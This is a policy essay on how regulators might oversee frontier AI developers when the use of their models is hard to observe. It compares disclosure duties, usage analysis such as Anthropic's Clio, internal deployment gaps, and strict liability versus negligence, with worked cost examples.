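# Regulating frontier AI developers when regulators cannot observe how their models are used

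## What can a regulator not see once a frontier model is in use?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what such systems can do. The same model may draft contracts, write software, tutor children in chemistry and keep lonely people company. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) reserved the term for highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. They wrote "could" because nobody can reliably predict which model will have such a capability.

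A developer is a company that trains a frontier model and offers it for use. A deployer is a company or public body that builds the model into its own product or work. The language-learning company Duolingo is a deployer because users of its Duolingo Max service converse with GPT-4, a model from the developer OpenAI. A regulator is a public authority that can set duties for developers and deployers and penalise those who breach them.

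Governments and the public get very little information about how AI models are used, according to *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024). The maker of an application receives what its users type. The host, the firm whose servers run the model, processes the same data, but its customers often expect it not to look. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which let anyone with suitable hardware run a copy), any records that exist are scattered across private machines. Governments have therefore relied on tests done before release, but Stein and colleagues object that these tests cannot fully predict what a model will do once people use it at work and at home.

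The tests leave out the setting in which a deployed model is used, the people who use it, and any attempts to misuse it. Developers see part of this, but regulators see hardly any.

### Settings, users and misuse

Regulators of AI can barely see how it is used in British social care. Social workers there have begun to use AI tools that transcribe conversations and summarise case notes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, looked at such tools in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland and interviewed 39 social workers and managers, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. Social Work Today reported that one of them described a tool's summary indicating that a client had thoughts of suicide, though the client had said nothing of the kind. An invented sentence is more serious in a care file than in the minutes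 of a sales meeting because it can change what happens to someone.

A separate study of long-term care records found that some models played down women's health needs. Words such as "disabled" and "complex" appeared more often in summaries about men. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care*, the university's own account of the research, reports that it is unclear which models the councils have bought. The researchers could therefore measure a given model's bias without knowing whether it affected any actual client.

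The people who use a model are just as hard to observe from outside. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. These figures rest on the company's own estimates, and OpenAI cautioned that because such events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the results considerably. Presumably, fewer people in crisis would use a homework app built on the same model, and many more would use a counselling app.

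Deliberate misuse is even harder to see, because the person responsible has reason to hide it. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that whether a model's output is harmful can depend almost entirely on context that nobody can see during development. A company that wants an internal newsletter and a propagandist can both use a model for copywriting, and their requests may read the same. They also noted that in February 2019 the chip company Nvidia released StyleGAN, a model that generates photorealistic human faces, for anyone to download, and that fake social media accounts with StyleGAN faces came to light later that year. A face made for a video game is the same kind of image as a face made for a fake account, and only the later use distinguishes them. StyleGAN was a narrow tool rather than a frontier model, but frontier models present the same difficulty.

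### Why one model has many failure rates

A little arithmetic makes the problem exact. Divide all use of a model into settings, where a setting c can be any distinct kind of use, whether place, user or purpose marks it off. Let q_c be the share of all use that falls in setting c, so that the shares add up to 1. Together these shares are the mix of uses, q. Let p_c be the model's failure rate in that setting. The overall failure rate F is then the sum, over all settings, of share times failure rate:

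F = Σ_c q_c × p_c

Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of ordinary conversations and 5% of conversations with people in crisis. If people in crisis account for 1% of use, the overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149%, or 1,490 failures per million conversations. If they account for 10% of use, the rate is 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% = 0.59%, or 5,900 failures per million. The overall rate roughly quadruples without any change to the model.

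Testing before release can estimate p_c for the settings that the testers thought of. It cannot cover every setting because, as Anderljung and colleagues noted, a general model might perform too many tasks to test exhaustively. Testing also gives no information about q, which depends on who uses the model. The developer has some influence over who that is, through marketing, price and age limits, but it does not choose individual users.

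The shares depend on whether one counts users or messages. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% was a share of weekly users, while its corresponding figure for messages was 0.05%, under a slightly broader definition that also included implicit signs. A regulator would have to choose the unit before it could set a limit. The formula also gives every failure equal weight, so a wrong date in an essay counts as much as encouragement to someone who is planning suicide, unless the definition of failure excludes trivial cases or gives serious ones more weight.

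### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists distinguish between hidden information and hidden action. Hidden information is a fact that one side has and the other lacks, as when a man applies for life insurance without telling the insurer about his chest pains. Economists call the resulting problem adverse selection, because at a given price the policy attracts the people most likely to claim. Hidden action is effort, or lack of effort, that the other side cannot observe, as when a woman insures her bicycle against theft and then stops locking it. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard.

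Once a frontier model is in use, a regulator faces problems of hidden information and hidden action. The information is hidden because the developer may know roughly how many of its users are in crisis, while the regulator does not. The action is hidden because the regulator cannot watch how many staff the developer assigns to follow up signs of misuse, or how quickly it repairs a safeguard that users have learned to get around. The regulator wants the developer to reveal what it knows to address the first problem, and wants the developer to be worse off when it is lax to address the second.

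With only an overall rate, the regulator cannot tell why the rate has risen. Suppose it rises from 0.149% to 0.59% in the invented example. People in crisis may now account for 10% of use, up from 1%. Or their share may have stayed at 1% while the developer let its safeguards decay, so that the model now fails about 49% of them instead of 5%.

### Rules about results and rules about steps

An outcome-based rule attaches consequences to harm or failure rates, whatever steps the developer took. In *Outcome-Based Regulatory Strategies for Promoting Greater Patient Safety*, Sugarman considered a rule that would require hospitals to reduce their error rates or pay substantial penalties, but let them decide how. A process-based rule requires set steps, such as tests or a written safety plan, whatever the result. Such a rule might require a hospital to count its instruments after every operation,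 and a hospital that did so would comply even if its patients fared no better.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, named a middle form in which the firm writes its own safety plan. The regulator decides what the plan must cover and may inspect it, but leaves the substance to the firm. American meat and poultry plants work under such a rule. Each plant must identify the points in its production line where it can stop contamination, set a limit for each point, and keep records that show whether it stayed within those limits. The rule still regulates process, but the people who know the plant choose the steps.

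These categories overlap in practice. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that outcome-based regulation looks absolute until the regulator issues guidance on how to comply. Enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm which followed the guidance need only correct the failure for the future, so the rule then largely governs the steps a firm takes.

Outcome-based rules appeal to a regulator that knows little. To write a good process-based rule, a regulator must know which tests catch the danger, which safeguards work, and whether either will still matter next year. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators of frontier AI are short of both expertise and information, and warns that specific rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. It recommends starting with broad principles under close supervision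 and moving towards specific rules later. An outcome-based rule spares the regulator most of this work by leaving the method to the developer, which knows its own model best and has an interest in finding the cheapest safeguard that works. It also reduces the problem of hidden action, since a developer that pays for its failures gains less by skimping where nobody is looking. Strict liability works in the same way, because it makes a firm pay for the harm it causes even if the victim can't prove carelessness. Under negligence, a firm is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, so liability again depends on the steps the firm took.

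All of this assumes that someone can count the failures. Coglianese and Lazer say that every performance standard requires the government to monitor results, and that the advantages of such standards shrink where monitoring is difficult or very expensive. An inspector can put a meter on a smokestack, but a case note that understates a woman's frailty looks like any other in the file, and she may never learn that a model wrote it. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) judge that the AI outputs a regulator would worry about are often too numerous to list, hard to define, or "practically impossible for any outside regulator to monitor".

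Even if the harm comes to light because the woman receives too little help and her family complains, someone must still trace it to a cause. The fault may lie with the model, the company that built the summarising tool, or the social worker who signed the note without reading it through. The council may also simply have run out of money. If the family cannot find out which model the council uses, they cannot identify its developer, even if a rule makes that developer responsible for outcomes.

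Overall failure rates can mislead a regulator comparing developers, because they depend partly on who uses each model. Two developers might both fail in 0.1% of ordinary conversations. One halves its failure rate with people in crisis, from 5% to 2.5%, and more of them then use its model, until they account for 10% of its use. Its overall failure rate is then 0.34%. The other still fails 5% of people in crisis, but they account for only 1% of its use, so its overall rate is 0.149%. A regulator that ranked the two by overall rate would punish the developer of the better model and teach every developer that the easiest way to look safe is to turn vulnerable people away.

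*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that regulators should focus on each application rather than the model, because the uses of a general-purpose model share no single regulatory objective. This approach is reasonable for narrow uses. Coglianese and Crum, who are sceptical of uniform tests for general models, think it reasonable to hold an AI-assisted car brake to the same standard as any other brake. But Anderljung and colleagues had already given a reason why this approach cannot be enough for frontier models. Dangerous capabilities may reach users whom nobody foresaw, outside any supervised sector, including criminals, who do not submit to inspection as hospitals do.

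Coglianese and Crum favour the middle form, with plans that developers write and outsiders can audit. This follows from a scheme that Coglianese and Lazer set out two decades earlier, in which regulators set targets for results where results are easy to measure, prescribe technology where firms are much alike and their technology is stable, and require firms to plan where neither holds. Frontier AI fits the last case about as well as any industry could. But planning requirements don't remove the regulator's ignorance. Coglianese and Lazer grant that firms have no motive of their own to reveal what they know or to carry out a costly plan for the public's benefit, and a regulator that cannot measure harm will struggle to tell a plan that works from one that merely reads well. One of their own cases was a Massachusetts law that required firms to draw up plans to use fewer toxic chemicals, but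 not to follow them.

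## How much do developers know about the use of their models, and how much do they publish?

A regulator can make a developer disclose only what the developer knows. OpenAI and Anthropic can learn a lot about what people type into ChatGPT and Claude, the assistants they run themselves. They can learn much less about the use of other companies' products built on their models, and their records usually stop when the user closes the chat.

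### Who holds which facts

Stein and colleagues sorted information about a model after its release into three kinds. Integration information covers which companies build the model into their products, and in which industries. Usage information covers what people do with those products. Impact information covers what happens to people as a result, including accidents and near misses. If a hospital buys a dictation tool, the contract is integration information and the doctors' dictation is usage information. Impact information would include a case where the tool transcribes a dose incorrectly and a patient falls ill.

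Hosts can usually supply integration information and application makers usage information, but someone generally has to go and observe impact. One company may also play several parts. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and runs the app. Mistral, a French developer, has offered its model Mistral Large through Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft processes that traffic. Roughly, the knowledge divides like this:

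| Who | Usually holds | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with its own app | Conversations, account histories, refusals, account closures | What the user did next |
| Developer whose model others build on | Sales, and the volume of traffic if it also hosts the model | Who the end users are |
| Cloud host | Volume of traffic by customer and region | The purpose of traffic that customers expect it not to read |
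| Deployer | What its own users type, and what its product is for | How the model fails in other products |
| User | What happened after the conversation | Whether the same thing happened to anyone else |

No row contains a count of people harmed.

Stein and colleagues also drew up a preliminary list of figures that governments could request, including the volume of use by industry and region, the purpose of requests (such as CV screening or therapy) and the number of requests a model declines. California and New York passed laws on frontier developers in 2025, but according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), the reports these laws require deal mainly with safety incidents and catastrophic risk. A regulator could not learn from these reports how much of a model's use goes to each purpose.

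### How a developer learns what its users do

Developers learn how their models are used from logs, which store what each user typed and what the model replied. Users send millions of messages a day, too many for staff to read, so developers use other models to read them.

The simplest tool is a classifier, which puts each message into one of a few fixed categories. It can be just a language model with a written instruction. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applies this method to WildChat, a public collection of chats, and prints one such instruction. The model must answer 1 if the user's last message is probably part of some work, and 0 otherwise. For example, "Rewrite this HR complaint" is a 1, and "does ice reduce pimples?" is a 0.

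A classifier finds only what its designer thought to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find uses nobody had anticipated. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning and groups summaries with similar numbers. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and description for the group. The system discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any group whose description still contains private information. Analysts can see the groups' titles and sizes without opening any conversations.

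To test the method, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This may overstate Clio's accuracy in practice, because artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones, and recognising a topic is easier than recognising a danger. Anthropic put the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81, which implies less than $500 for a million. At that price, it is hard for a developer to justify not knowing what people use its app for by citing the expense.

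For safety work, Anthropic also runs a version of Clio without the minimum group size or the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts. Anthropic used this version to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the company's rules.

Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers, which flag conversations that may break its rules. The classifiers flagged 60% of a group of conversations that asked for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% of a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These figures resemble the failure rates by setting, p_c, that a regulator would need, but they are not the same, because an unflagged conversation may have been harmless or the model may have refused the request. Anthropic could evidently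 produce many such figures, but it published only a handful.

### What the published studies cover

Tamkin and colleagues analysed one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. Web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of them, and writing, research and education accounted for between 6% and 10% each. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to discuss elderly care. The published results leave out all business customers, including those that use the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. Anthropic also ran Clio on part of its API traffic for safety investigations, but restricted those results to authorised staff.

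*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used classifiers to look for signs of emotional involvement, such as pet names, in ChatGPT conversations. Heavy users triggered every classifier more often than a comparison group did. The closer analysis covered about 6,000 heavy users who each held more than 80% of their conversations in English. Most of them triggered a typical classifier rarely or never, often in less than 1% of cases. The top tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

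An average would hide whether emotional conversations are concentrated among a few users. Two apps might have the same share of emotional conversations, even if one app's were spread thinly across all its users and the other's came mostly from a few hundred people. A regulator concerned with dependence would want to know which was true of an app, and the developer could tell from its account records.

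Published categories can hide as much detail as averages do. OpenAI has published a scheme that sorts conversations into 24 topics. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) applied it to conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, to compare them with OpenAI's own account of usage. One heading, Practical Guidance, included questions about both symptoms and religious practice, so a total for that heading would be of little use to a regulator of medical advice. The classifiers also ran on models supplied by OpenAI, the company under study.

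Outsiders cannot easily correct for any of this with their own data. Stein and colleagues warn that people who know they are sharing their conversations may be selective about which ones they share. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on two public collections of conversations, they found coding in both, but WildChat had many requests to write prompts for image generators, and LMSYS had more attempts to test what models would do. Neither collection is similar enough to Claude.ai's traffic to substitute for it.

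*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on disclosure across the industry. It scored 13 companies on 100 items of information that a company might make public. The average score was 25% for usage data, 29% for impact and 43% for monitoring after release. On usage data, Anthropic scored 60% and OpenAI 20%, while Google, Meta, xAI and three others scored zero. No company gave detailed figures for how much people used its flagship model. The scores cover flagship models as of May 2025, so they exclude disclosures about later models.

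The average total fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because certain companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. But 55 of the 100 items were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had deliberately made several harder to satisfy, so the size of the fall is weak evidence of how much disclosure declined.

A company can also score well on usage data without having the data. Under the scoring rules, it can earn a point by admitting that it lacks a fact and naming whoever holds it, which is a sensible way to reward candour. IBM scored 80% on usage data and Writer, which sells models to businesses, scored 100%, yet both say they lack information from deployers about how intensively people use their models and for what.

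The items under "impact" cover a model's main products, user numbers, largest customers and government contracts, and an assessment of its benefits. None covers how many people the model has harmed, and a company could satisfy them all without disclosing any harm. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), included items on affected individuals and on redress, and impact was then the least transparent area. Wan and colleagues kept only one of the 2023 impact items.

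### What developers cannot see

Some customers pay for the developer not to keep their data. Anthropic has "zero retention" agreements with certain trusted organisations, and excludes their conversations even from its safety investigations. Hospitals and banks have good reason to want such terms, so the missing conversations may well include some of the most sensitive.

When another company builds the product, the developer may see requests without knowing what they are for. Some British social workers, for example, use AI tools to summarise case notes. The developer of the underlying model might receive a transcript and an instruction to shorten it. It would not learn whether the social worker corrected the summary, or whether a client lost hours of care because of an error left in it. The deployer is better placed to find out, and how much it must tell the developer depends on the duties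 each owes the other.

When people run a model with published weights on their own machines, its developer cannot see even their requests. Meta, for example, receives no log from a copy of Llama running on someone else's machine. Five of the 13 flagship models that Wan and colleagues scored had open weights, including those of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Even a complete log can fail to reveal misuse. Tamkin and colleagues concede that Clio cannot reliably establish what a user intends, and that it may miss a person who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests to several different models. Each developer would then see only one piece and have no reason to think it was part of a larger project. Because Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, it is also unsuitable for spotting a single case of extreme misuse, which may matter more to a regulator worried about biological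 weapons than all the other conversations combined.

Most harm also happens after the conversation ends. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether he can take two medicines together, gets a wrong answer and collapses the next morning. Nobody has both the developer's record of the conversation and the hospital's record of the collapse. Stein and colleagues wanted governments to link such records, much as the US Food and Drug Administration combines doctors' reports with data on whole populations to decide whether a drug needs a new warning. Before governments could do the same for AI, hospitals would have to ask whether patients had consulted a chatbot.

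### Use inside the developer's own company

Developers know the most about how a model is used, and outsiders the least, when the company uses the model itself. Kwon and Casper call this internal deployment, meaning that the system does useful work only for the organisation that built it. Developers may use versions with weaker safeguards than the public gets, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. An internal system may also read the company's code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do.

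Internal systems don't attract the user complaints, tests by researchers, or attention from journalists and rivals that public products do. Kwon and Casper's examples show how little information outsiders have, since two of them rest on an on-stage conversation with Anthropic's chief executive and a social media post by OpenAI's.

A comparison of the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, the Californian and New York laws, and a bill before the US Congress found three gaps.

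- **It is often unclear whether the rules apply.** California and New York require developers to review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. The American bill could penalise a company that released a system without complying, but has no equivalent sanction for a system that never leaves the building.
- **Assessments happen at set moments, while internal systems change all the time.** A company might assess a system in January and then retrain it on its own code and connect it to new tools every week until March. The developer largely decides for itself whether these changes are big enough to report.
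- **Regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist.** The American bill would let officials demand code and model weights, but they would have to know whom to ask. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not the systems they run. Both state laws require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, without the data behind them.

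Kwon and Casper based these findings on laws and bills and did not examine any company. The gaps therefore show what a developer could withhold from a regulator, not whether any developer has done so. They are more hopeful about European law than about American law. They think a company that puts a system into service for its own use in the EU probably falls under the AI Act, though the boundaries remain untested.

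### Reasons to withhold, and how good they are

Privacy is the most respectable reason for developers not to publish more about how their models are used. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and few would want an official to read the transcript. But a regulator that wants to know the mix of uses needs only totals, such as the number of conversations last month that showed signs of a suicidal crisis, which identifies nobody. Anthropic reports that it found no private information in the groups Clio produced from 5,000 real conversations, although it could not offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy because the output is free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, examines how to extract private information from Clio's summaries.

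Protecting privacy limits what developers can disclose. Clio protects people partly by discarding small groups, which is where rare dangers are found. Results that are safe to publish will therefore be weakest on the cases that most alarm regulators. This is a reason to give regulators more detail than the public gets, under stricter controls, as Anthropic already does with its own safety staff.

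Developers also have commercial reasons not to publish usage data. Figures broken down by industry would show competitors where the customers are, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that such pressure discourages companies from releasing data even when the public would benefit. Here too, developers could disclose the data to a regulator without disclosing it to rivals. Britain's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies. Nuclear inspectors in the United States work on site with access to monitoring data, and drug companies must show regulators their trial protocols before testing begins. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similarly confidential government register of frontier models. It would include a summary of how each developer monitors its model after release, but the summary would not cover what the monitoring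 had found.

Stein and colleagues point out that if governments promised companies full secrecy, commercial interests could conflict with public safety. They add that some disclosure might help competition, because new firms could see which needs the existing ones neglect. IBM's score of 95 out of 100 on the Transparency Index suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, which demand such information before they buy, so its example doesn't show that OpenAI or Google could be as open with as little harm to their business.

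Security is a strong reason to withhold some facts and a weak reason to withhold others. Details of which requests get past a safeguard would help attackers, so a developer has good reason to keep them from the public until it has fixed the fault. The monthly number of closed accounts would help attackers very little. Companies already draw such distinctions when it suits them. Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason to withhold some of the information that Wan and colleagues looked for, yet both, like six of the other companies, disclose in outline how they protect their model weights from theft.

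Stein and colleagues object that requiring developers to report the misuse they detect gives them a reason to detect less of it. A company that searches thoroughly and closes 10,000 accounts may appear worse than one that barely searches and closes 1,000. A badly designed disclosure requirement could therefore leave developers knowing less about misuse than they do now.

The premise that developers hold the missing information is therefore about half right. They have, or could easily produce, the mix of uses in their own apps, the rates at which their safeguards miss particular kinds of request, and an account of how they use their own models. They publish little of this, and none of the reasons for secrecy justifies keeping all of it from a regulator. But nobody collects figures on what people do with private copies of a model, on misuse spread across several developers' models, or on how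 many people come to harm, so a disclosure duty would not provide them. To learn how often AI case notes mislead British social workers, for example, someone would have to compare a sample of the notes with recordings of the conversations they summarise.

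## Can liability for harm replace observation by the regulator?

Under liability, an injured person brings the evidence to court and the developer pays, so enforcement does not depend on developers reporting the harm they cause. If developers expected to pay for all of that harm, they would have their own reason to look for misuse and act on it, and a regulator would have less need to know who uses a model or how carefully its developer watches for misuse.

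*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, gives the standard account of when to rely on liability rather than safety regulation. It names four deciding factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, how likely that party is to escape a suit, and what each system costs to run. Developers know far more than regulators about their own models, which favours liability. But a developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and many smaller harms will never lead to a suit, which favours regulation.

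Liability could cost more or less to administer than regulation. In *liability for accidents* (2008), Shavell reports estimates that lawsuits incur a dollar or more in administrative costs for every dollar a victim receives. But those costs arise only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful and careless firms alike.

Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack the information to judge risks accurately and liability deters too little when some firms escape suit or cannot pay.

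### What a court has to know

Let x be the amount a developer spends on care, and h the harm if an accident happens. The chance of an accident falls as x rises. For a frontier model it also depends on the mix of uses q, so write it as p(x, q). Society wants the total of care and expected harm to be as low as possible:

x + p(x, q) × h

Under strict liability, the developer pays for care and expects to pay p(x, q) × h in damages, so it bears both parts of this sum. The level of care that minimises its own costs therefore also minimises society's. If q changes, perhaps because a counselling app adopts the model, the developer's best level of care changes too. The court needs to know only that the model caused harm and how much harm it caused.

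Under negligence, the developer pays h only if its care fell below the court's standard. If that standard is the best level of care for the actual mix of uses, the developer will meet it, since doing so costs less than being liable. But as Shavell points out, the court then has to calculate the best level of care and observe the actual level. With a frontier model, the court therefore faces the same problem as the regulator, usually years later, because it has to reconstruct who was using the model and how much each safeguard would have helped them.

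Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on monitoring that halves a 1% chance of $5 billion in harm. Monitoring would cut expected harm from $50 million to $25 million, so a developer that is strictly liable for all harm will buy it. Another developer sells a similar model mainly to accountants, and its chance of causing the same harm is only 0.24%. Monitoring would cut its expected harm from $12 million to $6 million, a reduction smaller than the cost of monitoring, so it will not buy it. Strict liability leads both developers to the right decision because each buys monitoring only if the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost.

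A court that applied negligence and could not tell the two developers apart would set the wrong standard for one of them. If it required monitoring from both, the second would buy it too, because $10 million is less than the $12 million it would otherwise expect to pay. If it required monitoring from neither, the first would save $10 million and the public would bear an extra $25 million in expected harm.

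Negligence also leaves victims to bear any harm that remains after reasonable care. Suppose the first developer expects to earn $20 million from a release after paying for the monitoring, and the remaining expected harm is $25 million. Society would be better off without the release, but a developer that has met the standard of care pays for none of that harm, so it goes ahead. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, thinks this gap is serious for frontier AI because some dangerous behaviour may be impossible to predict, and a court could not then name a precaution that the developer missed.

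Ramakrishnan (2026) rejects Weil's point in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. (Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation.) He argues that a court can find that releasing a model was itself careless, as courts have found with drugs too harmful for anyone to take. He also looked for a case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was unforeseeable, and found none. I expect few developers to try this defence, since a jury may well take "we could not predict what it would do" as an admission of fault.

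The formal case for strict liability has two weaknesses. First, strict liability makes a developer's care depend on what the developer believes about the risk, as Franzoni (2021) showed in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, so an overconfident developer will take too little care. Second, it charges the developer for harm without crediting it for benefits that it cannot sell. Ramakrishnan's example is a model that finds flaws in software, which both attackers and defenders can use. Its developer would pay for the attacks but receive nothing for those that defenders prevented. He thinks a court can weigh those benefits under negligence, whereas strict liability ignores them.

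### Harm that a developer cannot pay for, or that nobody traces

In the monitoring example, the developer pays for the entire $5 billion loss. Suppose instead that it can pay only $1 billion. The victims then bear the other $4 billion, and monitoring saves the developer only 0.5% of $1 billion, or $5 million. Since monitoring costs $10 million, the developer will not do it.

Or suppose the developer can pay in full, but victims trace only 30% of such harms to its model. Monitoring then saves it 30% of $25 million, or $7.5 million, and it again chooses not to monitor. Economists' remedy is to multiply damages by one over the chance of being held liable. *Deterrence and Damages* gives the example of a violation with a one-in-four chance of punishment, for which the penalty would be four times the harm. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), Polinsky and Shavell use the same reasoning to say when courts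 should award damages beyond compensation. Here the multiplier is 1/0.3, which raises damages from $5 billion to about $16.7 billion and restores the saving to $25 million.

| Position of the developer | Expected damages without monitoring | With monitoring | Saving | Buys it for $10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for all harm | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million | Yes |
| Can pay only $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | No |
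| Victims trace 30% of harms | $15 million | $7.5 million | $7.5 million | No |
| 30% traced, damages multiplied by 1/0.3 | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million | Yes |
| The same, but can pay only $5 billion | $15 million | $7.5 million | $7.5 million | No |

The last row shows that multiplied damages don't deter a firm that could not pay them. This developer needs about $6.7 billion before monitoring is financially worthwhile.

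A court also has to estimate the share of harms that victims trace, and nobody has that figure for any frontier model. The estimate can be fairly rough. In this example, where the true share is 30%, the developer still buys the monitoring as long as the court's estimate is 75% or less. But the true share probably varies a great deal between kinds of harm. A family may find a dead son's conversations on his phone, but someone who loses care because of a faulty AI case note has no such record. Even if she traced the error, a lawsuit could cost more than the care. Shavell notes that nobody sues in such cases, even where a very cheap precaution would have prevented the harm.

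Courts can make it easier to link a harm to a model. Ramakrishnan describes American judges who relaxed the proof of causation when the ordinary rules would have shut out a whole class of victims, as in asbestos cases. Judges tend to be more lenient when the defendant was plainly careless, and he doubts that strict liability would end such judgments about fault. Under strict liability, judges might still weigh fault covertly, or they might instead dismiss more cases for lack of proof that the model caused the harm.

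Catastrophes are harder for liability to address, because a bankrupt company cannot pay, whatever the rules of evidence. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence at least does better here than strict liability, and gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 1%. An advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. Under strict liability, the developer's expected cost with the basic programme is $60 million, which is the $10 million for the programme plus a 1% chance of losing its $5 billion. The expected cost is $75 million with the advanced programme and $205 million with the comprehensive one, so the developer chooses the basic one.

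Under negligence, a developer that meets the court's standard owes nothing. If the court requires the advanced programme, the developer will pay $50 million for it rather than risk $60 million, so negligence improves on strict liability. But the comprehensive programme is best for society, since it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents a further $800 million in expected harm. If the court required that programme, the developer would do better to keep the basic one and risk its assets, because $60 million is less than the $200 million the comprehensive programme costs. Ramakrishnan claims only that negligence gives a significant incentive towards both stronger programmes, and on his numbers that incentive is strong enough to make the developer adopt the advanced programme but not the comprehensive one.

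He adds that the gamble becomes more attractive after a disaster, because a developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose. It may rush ahead with a riskier product in the hope of earning enough to survive. A tax on expected harm would affect such firms earlier, but the authority would first have to estimate the risk.

### Whether liability discourages developers from looking

The discussion so far assumes that a developer knows its risks or will try to learn them. Ramakrishnan thinks the prospect of being sued gives a developer a reason not to look for them. A safety study can serve as proof of diligence, but a plaintiff's lawyer can also use it as evidence that the product can cause the injury, which helps to prove causation. The study also shows that the company knew of the danger, which may bring punitive damages, a sum the court adds to compensation as punishment.

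The monitoring example shows how large this effect could be, even under strict liability with no punitive damages. Suppose victims trace 30% of harms, so the developer skips the monitoring and expects to pay $15 million in damages. A $1 million study would reveal how its model causes harm, and once plaintiffs had the study they could trace 60%. The developer would then find the monitoring worth buying, and would expect to pay $26 million in total: $10 million for monitoring, $15 million in damages and $1 million for the study. The study and monitoring would together prevent $25 million in harm at a cost of $11 million, but the developer would pay $11 million more than it would without them, so it would rather not commission the study.

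For that reason, Ramakrishnan considers strict liability a partial solution at most. It makes proof of carelessness less important but proof of causation more important. His example is a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights. If the developer runs the model on its own machines, its logs may later contain evidence that an attacker used it. If it publishes the weights, victims of a cyberattack will struggle to prove which model the attacker used, so the developer may face less legal risk from the more dangerous form of release. Negligence law partly offsets this, because a jury may find that publishing the weights was careless.

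His evidence that firms behave this way comes from other industries, especially makers of toxic substances, so we don't know how large the effect is among AI developers. Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI published its estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning in October 2025, two months after the parents of Adam Raine sued it over their 16-year-old son's suicide. In its answer to that suit, OpenAI cited its testing of GPT-4o, including tests on mental health, as proof of reasonable care. So a negligence rule gives developers a reason to test, though perhaps mainly to run tests they expect to pass.

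The most developed proposal on the other side is *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It would make developers strictly liable if a frontier model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, whether in one event or cumulatively over any 12 months. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and capable of such harm. Victims and state attorneys general could sue, and a developer could not plead that its model had acted on its own.

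The Institute compares frontier AI to blasting and toxic chemicals, and doubts that the most powerful companies will take reasonable care. It also argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is locked inside the developer. (Its complaint that developers push liability onto smaller firms by contract raises the separate question of who in the supply chain should pay.)

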